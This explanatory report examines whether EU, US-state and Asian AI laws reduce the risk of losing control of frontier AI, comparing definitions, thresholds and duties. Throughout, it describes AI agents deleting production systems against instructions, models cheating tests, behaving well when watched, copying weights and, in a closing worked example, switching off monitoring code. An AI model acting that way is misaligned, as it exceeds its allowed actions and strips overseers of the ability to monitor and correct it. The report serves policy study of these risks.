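# Do AI Laws Reduce the Risk of Losing Control of AI? What Compliance Covers and What It Leaves Out

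## What is loss of control over AI, and how could a law reduce the risk?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be as mild as a program ignoring an instruction before its users switch it off, or as severe as permanent damage from a system nobody can switch off. The idea goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited when he wrote about the problem, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted four legal regimes that name loss of control as a risk for developers to manage: those of the European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois regimes take effect in 2027. All four are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general AI models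 of their time.

Mild cases of loss of control have already happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 case at Amazon's cloud business, where a coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) was given a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. People recovered from both incidents, but the laws are aimed at systems that could do far more damage and be much harder to stop.

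### Degrees and definitions

Most writing on loss of control doesn't define "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the freedom to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone can break the loop, and an AI far below superintelligence can cause that disruption. Control is also relative to who holds it, so a company may lose control of an AI agent while the society around it carries on as before.

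Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sort the possible outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their lowest degree, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US homeland security assessment and adjusted for inflation.

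The scale is more useful for describing loss of control than for measuring it. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the cost of only 12. The least costly would cost about $30 billion, so none of the 12 is a Deviation, the only degree with everyday examples. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes barely differ. They warn against treating the scale's boundaries as exact.

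The official definitions begin at different points on this scale. The EU's wording comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the July 2025 Code of Practice that deals with severe risks. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. California's wording comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The usual scientific reference is the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare.

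| Text | What counts | Harm or persistence required | Where it starts on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None in the definition itself | Deviation |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | A model evades the control of its developer or user | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Close to the Bounded line |
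| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | "Loss of control", left undefined | One death or bodily injury | Deviation |
| Bengio and colleagues | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Upper part of Bounded |

If a frontier model had deleted the database in the earlier example, neither Californian definition in the table would fit, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below a billion dollars. The EU wording arguably would. Stix and colleagues go further and suggest that a model that cheats to raise its test score already meets the EU definition, because the user could not reliably direct it to do the task. In practice, the Code is narrower than this wording suggests. It covers "systemic" risks, which have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, and its recitals call for interpreting doubtful cases in light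 of how likely and severe the harm is.

The two texts also differ in that California's "evading" describes a model's behaviour, while the EU phrase describes people losing control, which can happen without any evasion. Bollinger and colleagues report that as agents prove useful, their operators check the output less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to hand over. Such a gradual loss also fits poorly with California's requirement of a single incident. However, one clause of SB 53 applies even without an injury. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer in order to subvert its monitoring of the model, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

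Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that neither SB 53 nor the Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. The scientific definition has also changed. The 2025 edition of the safety report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues asked whether this included cases where recovery is possible but would require terrible sacrifices. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

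### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

In misuse, a person with harmful aims still controls the system, which does the harm it is told to do. In an ordinary malfunction, the system does its job badly, such as by inventing a source, and whoever notices can correct it or turn it off. Bengio and colleagues put malicious use in a separate category and treat reliability failures and loss of control as two kinds of malfunction.

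That grouping makes sense because a plain fault can set off a loss of control. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers: misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and what they call pure malfunctions. They argue that malfunctions would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment. Whether an event counts as a loss of control therefore depends on whether people can still steer and stop the system, whatever caused the event.

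Lawmakers do not always separate the categories. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That description would cover an attack by an agent that a criminal launched and left unsupervised, as well as an attack by an agent acting on no one's orders. Vetting customers and refusing dangerous requests help only against the first kind of attack, which is one reason the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, are a hard test for these laws.

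### What a law can do

A legislature has roughly eight tools, and most AI laws combine several of them.

- A ban forbids a practice or a type of system outright.
- Prior approval makes a developer wait for an official's consent before training or releasing a model.
- A duty to assess and mitigate obliges the developer to look for severe risks and to reduce those it finds.
- Disclosure puts the developer's plans and test results before the public or a regulator.
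- Incident reporting tells the authorities what has already gone wrong, within a deadline.
- An audit sends in an outsider to check the developer's conduct or claims.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm after the event.
- A power to stop lets an official order a model's withdrawal or shutdown, or obliges the developer to be able to shut it down.

Of these tools, lawmakers have mostly kept those that let the developer decide whether to release a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine texts: six US state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. All nine include risk assessment, risk mitigation and a published safety framework, which is a document explaining how a developer assesses severe risks and what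 it will do about them. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan dropped that requirement. In spring 2026 the White House considered a form of prior approval, in which the government would review the most capable models, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

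Whether any such tool lowers the risk of losing control depends on four conditions, which are the test for every law in the rest of this report. The conditions are this report's own, and no statute sets them out.

1. The law reaches the right developer at the right stage.
2. It demands an action.
3. The action lowers the risk.
4. Someone detects a failure to act, and the failure costs the developer something.

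The stage matters because control can be lost before a product exists. Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the company that built it, often to write code or run experiments. Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk especially acute there because an agent may be able to change the developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the pipelines that train and test it. Their working definition of loss of control in this setting takes timing into account, since people must be able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. For example, monitoring that takes thirty minutes to raise an alarm is little use if the agent can cause the harm in five. A duty that begins only when a developer places a model on the market, meaning first makes it available there, does not cover internal deployment before that point.

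A law that requires a developer to publish a safety framework doesn't necessarily require the developer to follow it. SB 53 requires both, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR's summary. But the developer still chooses most of what the framework promises.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the risk numerically, as analysts do for some kinds of cyberattack, but gave up the attempt. There is no agreed way to break a loss of control into steps, no record of catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of what models tend to do. So nobody can put an honest percentage on how much a given duty reduces the risk. We have to look instead at how it would reduce the risk, and we can use the control loop of Chin and colleagues to ask whether the duty helps people notice a problem, decide about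 it, or intervene.

Audits can also fail to detect the risk itself. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but METR reads the statute as a check on whether the developer followed the required procedures, not on whether its models are safe. On that reading, a company could pass by following every procedure and still be at risk of losing control of its models.

### Who counts: compute thresholds

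The EU and California both identify the developers that matter by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's law starts at 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

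A common rule of thumb gives the number. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word-pieces of its training text. Roughly two of the six go into making each prediction and four into working out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

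This model is well above the EU threshold and at about a third of California's. Its developer would have duties under EU law but none under SB 53, unless it also had a larger model. That can change after the first training run, because SB 53 also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of this training would bring the model up to California's threshold. Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains increasingly come from work after the initial training, so this clause matters more each year. They also find gains from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, but neither threshold counts that computation.

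The number of models above each threshold is uncertain. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is probably too low, because it includes only models from xAI and OpenAI, while METR also lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that the state laws govern.

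Compute is only a proxy for danger, so a compute threshold can cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. Newsom had the opposite worry when he vetoed SB 1047. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law focused on the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The EU can partly address both problems because the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, once a year from 2027.

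### The two positions

Supporters of AI laws argue that a company can drop a voluntary promise as soon as a rival pulls ahead, and that outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise until then. A law makes the promise binding, gives officials information before a disaster happens, and requires even careless developers to look for the danger. California's legislature took this view in SB 53, finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. A Brookings analysis describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that outsiders can monitor and enforce. In the EU, the chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, and their vice-chairs call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the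 world. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts that the code will push developers toward measurably safer practices.

Critics answer that the developer writes the framework, sets the danger thresholds and largely evaluates its own results, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee what a frontier model will do. If people lose control permanently, a report within fifteen days and a fine will not help. Bollinger and colleagues write that current governance frameworks "are not designed for loss of control". They argue that risk-based regulation depends on foreseeing harms, and that improving rules through experience depends on being able to undo mistakes. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. CSIS, which is friendlier to the state laws, still describes the measures they share as a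 minimum common denominator.

These critics want more law, and some of the supporters hold similar views. Bengio, who helped write the Code, has also insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". When he and the other chairs published their praise of the chapter, they also listed what the Commission still had to do, including expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The two sides mainly disagree about the third condition, namely whether people are much less likely to lose control of a model because its developer sincerely carries out a plan of its own design.

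## What harms do the broad AI laws address?

Most AI laws regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. They are mainly meant to prevent discrimination, unsafe products, deception and surveillance, and they rarely mention loss of control. Some of the duties they impose could still help people keep control of a system, especially the EU's rules on human oversight. How much these duties help depends on which systems they cover and who has to carry them out.

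### What the EU bans

The EU AI Act sets rules according to risk. It bans some practices, puts strict duties on high-risk systems (those for listed sensitive uses), and requires notices or labels for chatbots and deepfakes. All other AI systems face no requirements. An estimate from the drafting stage, which the European Commission still cites, put this group at 85% of AI systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

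The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover certain manipulative practices, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. They also cover emotion recognition at work and in education, the use of biometric data to infer traits such as sexual orientation, and most live biometric identification by police in public places. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the targets in *Prohibited practices* as manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance.

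Each of these bans concerns a person or organisation using AI on other people. An agent would not break any of them just by ignoring an order to stop. The Commission does consider two of them relevant to agents, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, because a developer may need to build in safeguards that keep an agent from doing either.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply even if the provider never intended the system to generate such material, as long as it does so foreseeably and reproducibly and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. EU law can therefore ban a system for unintended behaviour, and legislators could use similar wording for agents that deceive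 their overseers. That would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can test an image generator by repeating a prompt, but a deceptive model might behave well during an inspection.

The Commission reviews the bans and the high-risk list every year. In 2026 it identified one gap, which concerned intimate images and child abuse material, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições* (2026), a notice on the Portuguese government's digital portal.

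### The EU's high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. No entry concerns loss of control, and neither a system's capability nor its freedom to act puts it on the list.

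The infrastructure entry comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, where a system that no one could stop might quickly hurt many people. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a system intended only for automation or better performance no longer counts as having a safety function. An agent that balances load on a power grid could still qualify, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

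The Act places duties on the provider of a high-risk system, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The wording of these duties is in *Article 9*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, and in *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, evaluate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must keep doing this throughout the system's life.
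- Logging (Article 12): the system must automatically record events that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes and monitor its operation.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
- Robustness (Article 15): the system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.
- Use (Article 26): the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell affected workers about it.

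Article 14 has the most to do with control. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that acts by itself should need stronger oversight than a tool that only gives advice.

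The recitals of the Omnibus list the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency. "Unpredictable model behaviour" could describe the start of a loss of control, but the provider only has to manage it as a risk that arises when the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways.

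None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities companies need to comply were late.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
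| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without ever complying with Article 14. Vendors of AI agents may find it harder to use this exemption, since they often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

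### Laws outside the EU

China's binding rules deal mostly with content and services for the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for illegal content and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

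One Chinese rule does apply to research. The 2023 measures on ethics review require outside experts to conduct a second review of work on highly autonomous decision systems in settings that pose safety or health risks. This could make a developer think about control before it has a product, though the requirement depends on the planned setting, not the model's capability.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework goes further than the binding rules. Its second version, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI and lists preventing this among its principles. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. For now it is mainly evidence of what officials worry about, though they could turn parts of it into mandatory standards.

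South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates AI by use and also sets a duty for very large models. The use-based rules cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, health care, hiring and loans. They require a risk management plan, explanations for users and human supervision, much like the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

Article 32 of the Korean Act applies to systems whose training compute passes a threshold the government sets by decree. The decree puts it at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. Operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

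Of the use-based laws discussed here, Article 32 could do the most against loss of control. It requires action, and "throughout the system's life" could include the period before release. However, it doesn't mention loss of control, which is why METR doesn't include South Korea in its count of four regimes. An operator could concentrate on other risks unless the ministry tells it to look for this one. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). An operator that neglects Article 32 can be fined only after defying a corrective order, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

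Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes almost no duties. It sets up a government headquarters for AI strategy and lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then issue guidance. Businesses are expected to cooperate with public policy, but the law sets no fines and does not require anyone to assess a model or be able to stop it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify the convention must pass or adapt their own laws to comply with it. Article 16 requires them to have measures for identifying, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. A state could use this article to justify rules on loss of control, but the convention does not require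 them. The convention generally does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

US state laws on automated decisions are narrower still. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires them to tell workers when they use it. The amendment is separate from the state's frontier law and does not require employers to be able to switch off the AI agents they use.

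### Does compliance reduce the harm?

Supporters argue that these laws make deployment responsible by giving specific people specific duties. Before a sale, someone at the provider must write down what could go wrong. The deployer must put a competent person with the authority to intervene in charge of oversight. If the system harms someone, investigators have logs to examine and a company to hold responsible.

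This account of how the laws could work is sensible, but it depends on companies actually doing these things. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. A real control would need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves.

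There is no evidence from the EU yet either way, because its high-risk duties have not begun. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides an early test. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job seeker would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

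That is an audit rate of under 5%, but the other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. The investigators could not tell whether an employer with no audit on its website was using no such tool, had judged its tool exempt, or was ignoring the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

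EU law closes part of this loophole. *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a hiring tool off the high-risk list. But a provider can still decide that its tool is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act required such a provider to register a summary of its reasons, but the Omnibus removed that requirement.

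The New York studies examined whether employers obeyed the law and whether officials noticed when they didn't. Neither study measured whether discrimination fell, so even the 18 published audits don't show that the law made hiring fairer. Bias is also comparatively easy to audit because auditors can count how many applicants a tool selects from each group, whereas they have no comparable count for loss of control.

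### A hiring agent with full Article 14 compliance

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 store manager jobs. It uses an AI agent that a software vendor built on another company's frontier model. The agent reads the CVs, checks licences in public registers, emails applicants about missing documents, scores everyone and proposes a shortlist of 60. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes ranking tools like this as high-risk even when recruiters can override every score.

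Suppose also that the high-risk duties already apply and that both companies comply in full. The vendor has assessed the risks and certified its own compliance, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can need certification by an outside body. The retailer has put a trained recruiter in charge, who has access to the logs and a stop button, and the authority to reverse any decision.

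The recruiter can catch many failures. If the agent overlooks an applicant's licence, she can find the error by comparing its summary with the CV and the register. If it sends rejections that nobody has approved, she can stop it. If it gives women lower scores than men with similar experience, she may see the pattern by comparing scores across the logs. If an applicant has hidden instructions to the agent in a CV, the vendor's security measures may block them. If they don't, a strangely high score may alert her.

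Her chances depend on how common a fault is and where she looks. If she reads only the shortlist, she never sees the 1,940 applicants the agent turned down. Suppose she instead checks 100 applications at random. If the agent has mishandled 100 of the 2,000, she is more than 99% likely to find at least one of them. If it has mishandled only two, the chance is about 10%:

1 − (1900/2000 × 1899/1999) ≈ 0.10

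This optimistically assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and working context cause this over-reliance. A recruiter with a few seconds per file will probably defer to the score even if her training warned her against it.

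Other failures begin in the frontier model, before the vendor has built anything. Training could leave a model with a tendency to behave well when it detects a test and differently at other times, or to get around restrictions that block its goal. Sorting CVs might never trigger such a tendency, in which case the recruiter would see reasonable scores and clean logs and have no reason to press the stop button. Pressing it would stop only one retailer's agent, while the same model kept running for other customers and inside the company that trained it.

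The vendor isn't much better placed. Article 9 requires it to look for risks that its product could pose in hiring, which gives it no reason to investigate whether the model would sabotage its developer's monitoring. It also can't retrain the model from scratch if it finds something worrying. Its best option is Article 25, which requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But that information is meant to help the vendor comply with its own duties, so a model developer could supply everything needed for a fair hiring tool without disclosing anything about how the model behaves in the developer's own laboratory.

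### Do oversight, logging and security help anyway?

A defender of the broad laws could reply that, whatever the danger, people have to notice the problem, decide what to do and intervene. Article 12 helps them notice, and Article 14 helps with all three steps. The security duty makes it harder for an outsider to take over the system. A company that has practised stopping a hiring agent should also be quicker to stop a more dangerous one.

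The reply is right about mild cases. Amazon's coding agent might not have caused an outage if a person had needed to approve deleting the live system. But fixing software isn't on the EU's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not apply to such an agent unless it served as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Vendors may add approval steps and logs to all their products once customers who use AI for hiring need them, which would spread the benefit beyond the listed uses. This is plausible, but nobody can measure it before the duties begin.

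The duties are weaker when a system acts against its overseers. Article 12 does not require the provider to store logs where the system can't alter them. A stop button works only if someone presses it in time and nothing the agent has started elsewhere keeps running. The security duty mainly concerns attacks on the system by third parties, but in the incidents of 2026 the agents broke into other people's systems. A careful provider could deal with all of these problems, and regulators have a basis for insisting on it in high-risk uses, because oversight must match the system's autonomy. To cover the underlying model, similar duties would have to apply to the company that trains it, starting before any customer has a stop button.

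## What does the EU require of developers of the most capable models?

The EU AI Act gives companies that train frontier models their own duties. Article 51 covers general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to identify them. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the developer can then argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

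Article 55 gives these developers four duties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the wording in *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, part of its online guide to the Act.

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
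- Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Article 55 does not mention loss of control or define a sufficient test or an acceptable risk. The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail in the ten commitments of its safety chapter.

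### The framework and the four compulsory risks

A developer that signs the Code must first write a safety framework. In it, the developer defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards for each, states who in the company is responsible for what, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The developer must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. The AI Office might therefore have only a week to read the framework before a developer's first model is released.

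The developer then identifies the model's risks. It must always assess four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

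The European Commission's chapter defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. An appendix lists what developers should examine when they look for the sources of a risk, and separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do).

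| Capabilities | Tendencies |
|---|---|
| Carrying out cyberattacks | Departing from what people intend |
| Helping to acquire or spread weapons | Departing from human values |
| Causing serious, lasting violations of fundamental rights | Using its capabilities in harmful ways |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Inventing information or obscuring its sources |
| Operating autonomously | Discriminating |
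| Learning new tasks | Performing unreliably |
| Planning and forecasting over long periods | Acting without reasonable regard for the law |
| Reasoning about itself, including whether it is in a test | Seeking power or resisting changes to its goals |
| Evading human oversight | Colluding with other AI systems |
| Replicating or improving itself, or changing its own environment | Coordinating badly or conflicting with other AI systems |
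| Automating AI research | |
| Handling text, images, sound and other media | |
| Using tools, including a computer | |
| Controlling physical systems | |

The appendix adds circumstances that can make these traits more dangerous, such as access to tools, weak human oversight and the ability to run many copies at once. Several entries describe ordinary product features. A developer that wants to sell a useful agent needs a model that uses tools and plans ahead, so a lot depends on how well the developer measures the model's tendencies.

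### Analysis, acceptable risk and safeguards

For each risk, the developer gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The tests must reflect the state of the art, include open-ended exploration, and minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers by deliberately doing badly. Testers must get suitable access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

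The developer compares the results with criteria from its own framework. It must define its risk tiers by measurable capabilities and may also include the model's tendencies. It must also add a safety margin for errors in the tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that might fail. If it finds any risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

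This is the strongest provision in the Code because it requires a developer to hold back a model that fails. But the developer decides what counts as failing and chooses the safeguards, which might include filtering the training data, retraining the model, monitoring its output or limiting access to vetted customers.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless the developer can show that it is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator is also exempt, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access for further research. It may ask them to delay publishing their findings, normally for no more than 30 business days.

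The security rules are also relevant to loss of control, because the Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models. A developer must guard against a model that sabotages training or copies its own weights (its trained parameters) out of secure storage. To prevent copying, the developer can, for instance, run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But the security commitment, including these protections, does not apply if an open-weight model is more capable than the developer's model.

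### Reports to the AI Office

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report and must give the AI Office access to it by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version straight away. The report must include the developer's justification for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines the justification.

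Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which depend on the harm.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

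The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

This table has no separate row for loss of control. A model that copies its weights to an outside server would fall under the five-day rule. If a model switches off its monitoring and no serious harm follows, the event counts at most as a "near miss" under the Code. The developer may then have to revise its framework or Model Report, but no deadline in days applies. These near misses are probably the best early warning of a more serious loss of control, so a regulator would want to hear about them quickly.

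### One model, from failed test to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell it in the EU as a coding agent. Italics mark each decision the company can make without the AI Office's consent.

Months earlier, the company wrote its framework and set the limits for its next loss-of-control tier. A model reaches this tier if it can evade the company's standard monitoring program in half of its attempts when testers ask it to, or if it does so unprompted in more than 5% of ordinary tasks. The company could have left out the second limit because it concerns a tendency. Unprompted evasions would then still count towards the risk estimate, but would have no fixed limit.

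The company *chooses two scenarios* to study. In one, the agent disables a customer's logs to finish a job faster. In the other, it weakens the company's own monitoring code. The company then *designs the tests* and gives the model 500 coding tasks, with an instruction to leave the monitor running. The model switches the monitor off in 12 tasks, or 2.4%. When testers ask it to defeat the monitor, it succeeds in 30% of attempts.

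Both results are below the limits. But 12 cases in 500 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 4.1% (a 95% confidence interval), and the company has to leave a safety margin. It *sets the margin at two percentage points*, which lowers the working limit for unprompted evasion from 5% to 3%. Since the true rate could be as high as 4.1%, the company *judges the risk unacceptable* and stops the release. With a margin of half a point, the working limit would have been 4.5% and the model would have passed.

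The company *chooses its safeguards*. It trains the model not to touch the monitor and adds a second monitor that the model can't reach. In a new set of 500 tasks, the model evades monitoring once. The true rate could now be as high as about 1.1%, which is well within the limit.

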